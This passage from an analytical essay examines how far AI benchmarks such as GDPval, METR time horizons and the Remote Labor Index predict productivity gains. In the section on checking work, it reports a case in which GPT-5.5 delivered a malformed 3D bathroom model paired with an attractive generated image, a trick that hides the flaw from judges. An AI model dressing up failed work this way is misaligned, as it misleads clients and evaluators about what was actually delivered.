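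Clients don't treat every requirement as essential, either. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes a test by the freelance marketplace Upwork, using 322 real jobs. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked each as critical, important, optional or a pitfall. A job counted as complete only if the AI met every critical and important criterion. If only five of the ten requirements in the illustration were essential, and the AI had a 65% chance of meeting each, the acceptance rate would be 0.65⁵ ≈ 12%. Upwork also chose jobs that favoured the AI, with fixed prices and a clearly defined scope, and left out open-ended ones.

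Hong and colleagues offered the 65% score as a possible explanation for AI's slow economic impact. They expect that as more tasks pass the threshold, people will hand those tasks over to AI and the effects will grow. This explains well why AI has taken over few whole tasks, but it does less to explain flat productivity, because an imperfect draft can still save time. If a report takes four hours to write, and an AI draft takes one hour to check and another to fix, the draft halves the work even though it fails the test. The saving disappears if the errors are hard to find. To catch Astra's mistake, a researcher would have to check the experiment's settings and notice that the budget was too small, which takes much of the skill needed to run the experiment.

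For GDPval, the better explanation of the gap is still that the tasks are self-contained. The arithmetic doesn't explain it, because the judges compared whole pieces of work, so a model with a 74% win-or-tie rate was already matching or beating a professional on most of them.

### What realistic tests cost

Hundreds of experts worked on GDPval, and Ho guessed in a post for Epoch AI that it had cost millions of dollars. That looks like a poor return if the goal was a lasting benchmark.

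Real work can be cheap to acquire, however. The Remote Labor Index paid freelancers an average of $41 for an old project, so 240 of them would cost about $10,000. Testing costs more, and it has to be repeated for each new model. Fable 5 alone could have used up to $36,000 of computing, not including pay for the people who judged its work.

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing those people with an AI judge, which would save a lot. The judge opened the files in real applications, and the team tuned it until it matched human verdicts on four earlier systems. But it passed far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for tracking relative progress.

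Checking this work is difficult because it requires the same skills as doing it. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, malformed 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture of the finished room, which it had made with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around inside it to notice the trick, and AI systems are still bad at operating the software this requires.

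Human judges disagree with one another too. On GDPval they agreed about which output was better only 70% of the time, according to Justified Posteriors. As a rough model, if we ignore ties and assume that one output in each pair really is better and that each judge independently picks it with probability p, two judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.7 when p is about 0.82. A model whose work was always worse would then still win about 18% of comparisons, and one whose work was always better would win only about 82%. In the first freelance results, AI won or tied on just 2.5% of projects, so those judgments must have been less noisy, presumably because the failures were obvious.

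The score graders count as passing matters as much as whether they agree. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes a study in which models from late 2025 scored a 7, or "minimally sufficient", on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of scoring a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%, however much time they had. Whether those models were ready for work depends on which level of quality the employer needs.

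Realistic tasks also go out of date. Over half of GDPval's tasks involve web research, and about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is much easier when the model can look up what happened.

Epoch's test avoids some of these problems by being small and local, but this limits what anyone can conclude from it. It covers 11 tasks from one research institute, whose staff wrote the standard and have an interest in whether AI can meet it. The result is useful to Epoch, but a hospital's billing department could learn little from it and would have to run its own trial.

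Another way to save money is to test only where AI is likely to matter most. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, on which GPT-6.2 Astra leads. They deliberately left out government and real estate, and called it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because many tasks are already not worth the price of a top model. That is sensible for someone deciding which model to buy, but it is a step backwards for measuring AI's effect on the whole economy, which also depends on the industries where AI is too expensive to be worth using.

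On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham and Adamczewski defended building harder benchmarks despite the cost. They thought saturation was less alarming than it seems, and discussed how AI can speed up making new tests. Burnham's point about quickly saturated tests also applies to GDPval, since nobody could have learned from GPQA that AI would match experts on realistic tasks without moving the productivity figures.

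Some tests also produce something useful when AI passes them. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of research questions that mathematicians haven't solved, so a correct answer is new mathematics. The basic chart task had a similar benefit on a much smaller scale. Once Fable 5.1 mastered it, Epoch could no longer use it as a test item but could make charts more cheaply.

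## What can a benchmark score tell a forecaster about economic impact?

Forecasters would like a benchmark to be a leading indicator, a measure that moves before the outcome they are forecasting. In his February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho thought GDPval had the best chance of being one for job automation, but concluded that it had fallen short. A high score shows that AI can do the tasks in the test. For output per hour to rise, AI must also do the real versions of those tasks reliably enough that checking its work doesn't use up the time saved, firms must adopt it, and their staff must have something useful to do with the time they save.

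These steps multiply, so the effect shrinks quickly. In a hypothetical insurance industry, staff spend 20% of their hours writing to claimants, and AI scores 90% on a benchmark of such letters. Real claims have missing documents, so AI produces a usable draft for only 60% of them. Each usable draft saves half the writing time, even after checking, and half the industry uses AI. The saving is 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 3% of all hours. A benchmark score of 100% would not increase the saving if the documents were still missing, but it would double to 6% if every insurer used the existing model.

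### Slow adoption

The last step in that example is the main rival to Ho and Denain's explanation: AI may already be able to do a lot of valuable work, and firms are just slow to reorganise around it. Some historical evidence supports this. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, Boaz Barak cites work by the economists Jones and Tonetti in which the share of tasks done by machines grew slowly and steadily over the past 80 years, even as computers and the internet arrived.

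Recent polling also fits this explanation. Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task. According to the same newsletter post, many keen users talk to chatbots all the time but never use agents, which can carry out a series of actions on a computer. But we would expect the same polling results if AI couldn't do the whole task, so the polling doesn't show which explanation is right.

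OpenAI itself is a better place to look, because adoption can hardly be the bottleneck there. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Yet in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help only an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

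So a large gap between tests and work remains even where people use AI as much as they can, which supports Ho and Denain. But 46% is still a lot of half-day tasks. If an ordinary software firm gives AI almost none of its own, slow adoption must explain some of the difference between that firm and OpenAI. Both explanations can be true, and they reinforce each other, since a manager who can't tell which half of the output is bad has a sensible reason to delay adopting AI.

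### What a time horizon measures

Most benchmark scores have no natural unit. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* argues that the slope of a score over time therefore means little, because ten points at one end of the scale may represent far more progress than ten at the other. It names time horizons as one of the better measures because their unit is hours of human work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success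 from the human time.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its reliability varied from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who could identify the reliable third in advance could hand those tasks over straight away.

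Some employers need a model to succeed more than half the time. GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, was 26 minutes at 80% success, about 5.3 times shorter than at 50%. That gap is 2.4 doublings, so if horizons double every six months, the 80% horizon would take more than a year to reach the current 50% horizon. Even 80% is a low standard for work such as payroll.

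METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks are self-contained, and its human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code might finish an eight-hour task in much less than a day. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks were used.

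By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published a new version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing figures from The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

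Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. One was to design a new evaluation of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR did rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check. A forecaster therefore has a good trend line for tasks that are easy to check, but the evidence for other work is closer to anecdotes.

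### A gap in level and a gap in growth

The economic meaning of a time horizon depends heavily on whether any gap between benchmarks and real work is in level or in growth, a distinction that Barak draws. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, a horizon that doubles steadily is a straight line. A gap in level would put real work on a lower line with the same slope, while a gap in growth would make its line less steep. Barak is sure that a "messiness tax" applies to models on real work, but suspects that it may only divide the horizon by a constant, without changing the doubling time.

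Computer use gives an idea of the numbers. The finding that its horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline ones comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and in February 2026 Ho took both to be doubling about twice a year. If one kind of work is *g* times behind and doubles every *D* months, it reaches today's headline level after log₂(*g*) × *D* months:

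| Starting gap | Doubling time of the slower work | Wait to reach today's headline level | Gap by then, if the headline doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 6 months | 32 months | 40 times |
| 100 times | 6 months | 40 months | 100 times |
| 100 times | 12 months | 80 months | 10,000 times |

Even a hundredfold gap, if it stays constant, means a delay of only a little over three years. If both horizons now double every four months, the delay is 21 to 27 months. In the last row, the delay is twice as long, and the headline figure becomes less and less informative about real work.

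The slope matters even more for the economy. Barak considers an industry in which the share of tasks longer than *T* is proportional to 1/*T*, so each doubling of the horizon halves the share that AI can't yet do. If the horizon doubled every six months, AI would go from being able to do half the tasks to 31/32 of them in two years. A constant messiness tax would delay this transition without making it longer, while a one-year doubling time would make it take four years. Barak calls the assumption extremely aggressive because it ignores adoption and would break with the historical pattern of slow automation.

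The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size (1.2 doublings) would shift a forecast by about seven months at Ho's rate, which is tolerable if the forecast runs for years.

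But this doesn't establish the slope for real work, and the evidence on that conflicts. Naam found that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. Naam's ratios imply an internal horizon of only about 12 minutes. But the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, that rise would imply roughly 1.8 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or about one every four months, which is as fast as the headline trend.

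Both results could be right if agents got better at long tasks faster than they became dependable on short ones. Alternatively, OpenAI's researchers may have learned which tasks were worth handing over, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks and publishing the results would distinguish between these explanations.

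For computer use, METR warned that its result for any single benchmark was noisy, and the 40-to-100 range is now old, though *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) still quoted it in November. Task length may also be the wrong measure of difficulty. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, agents took more steps on tasks that took people longer, but their success tracked human time much less closely than it does in software. Success also depended on seeing the screen correctly and reacting to it.

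Equal proportional increases in task length may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer-use tasks have a similar range where difficulty hardly rises, agents now limited to tasks of a few minutes could improve suddenly and then slow down.

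### Ho tries to automate his job

Ho picked three tasks from his work at Epoch AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each. He then forecast when AI would do them well enough for him to use the results. This was his alternative to searching "under the streetlight", where measurement is easy.

| Task | What went wrong in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | 50% chance by |
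|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface for an economic model | Worked, but gave wrong predictions and lacked features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Stilted, with errors and unsupported claims | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two sites | Copied the main text but botched the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The web interface was for GATE, Epoch's model of how AI automation might affect growth, which has over forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, quickly built a good-looking page, but its growth figures were far from the real model's. For the article, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments over two rounds. Opus added the missing graphs and links but made new mistakes, and he felt he would be better off starting again. The publishing task was the most alarming, because at one point the cursor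 hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled post to more than ten thousand subscribers. Someone would still need to watch an agent that made that mistake even one time in fifty.

Only some of these forecasts rest on a trend. For the web interface, Ho started from METR's headline horizon, then about six hours, and expected it to reach roughly a day by December. The task would take a person several days and the model's mathematics was fiddly, so he gave a 10% chance of success within the year. The forecast date for publishing also fits a calculation from the horizon well. Dividing a five-hour headline horizon by 100 or 40 gives 3 to 7.5 minutes, which would have to double 4 to 5.3 times to reach the two hours the task takes. At two doublings a year, an agent would have a 50% chance of completing it some time between February and October 2028. For the article, Ho had no trend to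 extend and called his method "vibes-based forecasting".

METR's time horizon has since grown faster than Ho expected, to about a working week by November. Based on task length alone, the web interface should now be roughly within models' abilities, a year earlier than he forecast. Every model fell short in Epoch's later trials, which included interactive tools and short reports. Those trials used different tasks, so they don't settle his forecasts, but they do suggest that his low odds for 2026 were reasonable. Rerunning the GATE task would take little effort and would test whether models with a longer horizon are closer to producing finished work.

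### What happens to the rest of the job

Even if AI masters all three tasks on schedule, Ho doesn't expect to lose his job by early 2029, because he expects other parts of the job to become the bottleneck. For example, Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If Claude became better at that, the hard part would be understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups on the spot. People often don't notice such skills until the rest of the work has become easy, so they tend to leave them out of lists of tasks.

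A simple model from the economist Benjamin Jones, which Barak explains, shows how much the remaining human work matters. If people must still do a share *ρ* of the work, and AI does the rest *λ* times as fast as they did, productivity rises by a factor of 1 / (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*λ*). With half the work automated, the factor is 1.82 if AI is ten times as fast and 2 if it is infinitely fast. So once AI does half of a job ten times as fast as people did, further progress on that half can add at most about another 10%. Reducing the human share from a half to a tenth could raise the factor from 2 to as much as 10.

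The same limit applies to whole industries. Barak puts software at about 2% of GDP, so automating all of it would directly raise GDP by only about 2%. The gain could be larger if cheaper software made other industries more productive, but coding benchmarks don't measure that effect.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's combined capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in apparently unrelated subjects. A forecaster can use the ECI to extend the general trend or to notice when it changes. METR used it to look for a change at Anthropic and found that capabilities had been advancing since October 2025 at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). According to METR's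 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the support for this result is hard to assess from outside.

The ECI's usefulness for predicting effects on jobs depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's August post offers two possible explanations. AI companies may buy training data for each subject separately and make sure that every release improves on all of them. A higher ECI would then be weak evidence of progress on work for which nobody has bought data. Or the scores may reflect a general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, in which case a higher ECI should mean better performance in jobs that no benchmark covers. Testing models on material far from anything in their training would help to decide between these explanations.

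The index also inherits the tidiness of the tests it combines, and its scale is partly a modelling choice. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* again compares the scale to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The August post expresses the hope that an extra ECI point might one day translate into revenue. That would be very useful, but a chart of the two rising together wouldn't show this link, because almost everything in AI has risen since 2023. The evidence would be more convincing if customers moved their spending to a model soon after it took the lead, and moved more when the lead was larger.

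### What to track alongside scores

Ho suggests that economists, lawyers and others repeat his exercise, each with three tasks from their own work, and record where the AI fails and when they expect it to succeed. This is subjective, but it captures the missing context and awkward software that benchmarks leave out. The records would be more useful if people also noted how long they spent checking and fixing the output, since that determines whether a failed attempt still saved time.

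Companies could supply better data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for AI research in particular, according to a summary of the paper. They include how researchers divide their time, how much staff think AI speeds them up, and how much of the research budget is spent on capital. Time use is especially informative for a forecaster because it would show the bottleneck moving. If coding scores rose and researchers stopped writing code but spent the same hours reviewing it, the time-use data would show that reviewing had taken up the time saved.

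Interpreting such data requires a good list of the tasks that make up the work. Economists usually take theirs from O\*NET. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies and found that most research on AI's impact relies heavily on O\*NET. But O\*NET's descriptions are very broad. For example, one task for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly anything an AI researcher does.

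In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), Denain, Kwon and Ho proposed a finer list of tasks for research at leading AI companies. The list has over sixty tasks in six categories. They rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person leads the work and AI speeds up parts of it; at 4, AI does most of the work and a person supervises. The list would show which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers, and forecasters could track the share of tasks at each level and extrapolate the trend.

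An average score for the proposal's "Run" category would hide which task was slowing the work. The category includes both monitoring training runs and keeping the systems that serve models running, but OpenAI's agents were far better at monitoring than at writing serving code. Averaging the ratings would also hide what work people still do. Ten tasks rated 4 have the same mean as eight rated 5 and two rated 0, but people supervise all ten tasks in the first case and do two entirely by hand in the second.

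Denain, Kwon and Ho acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that the list probably has gaps. The list also describes research as people do it now. AI systems might not need to write a memo summarising their findings, for instance, if they can share them another way. They might also make progress by a route that doesn't resemble human research, which the list would miss.
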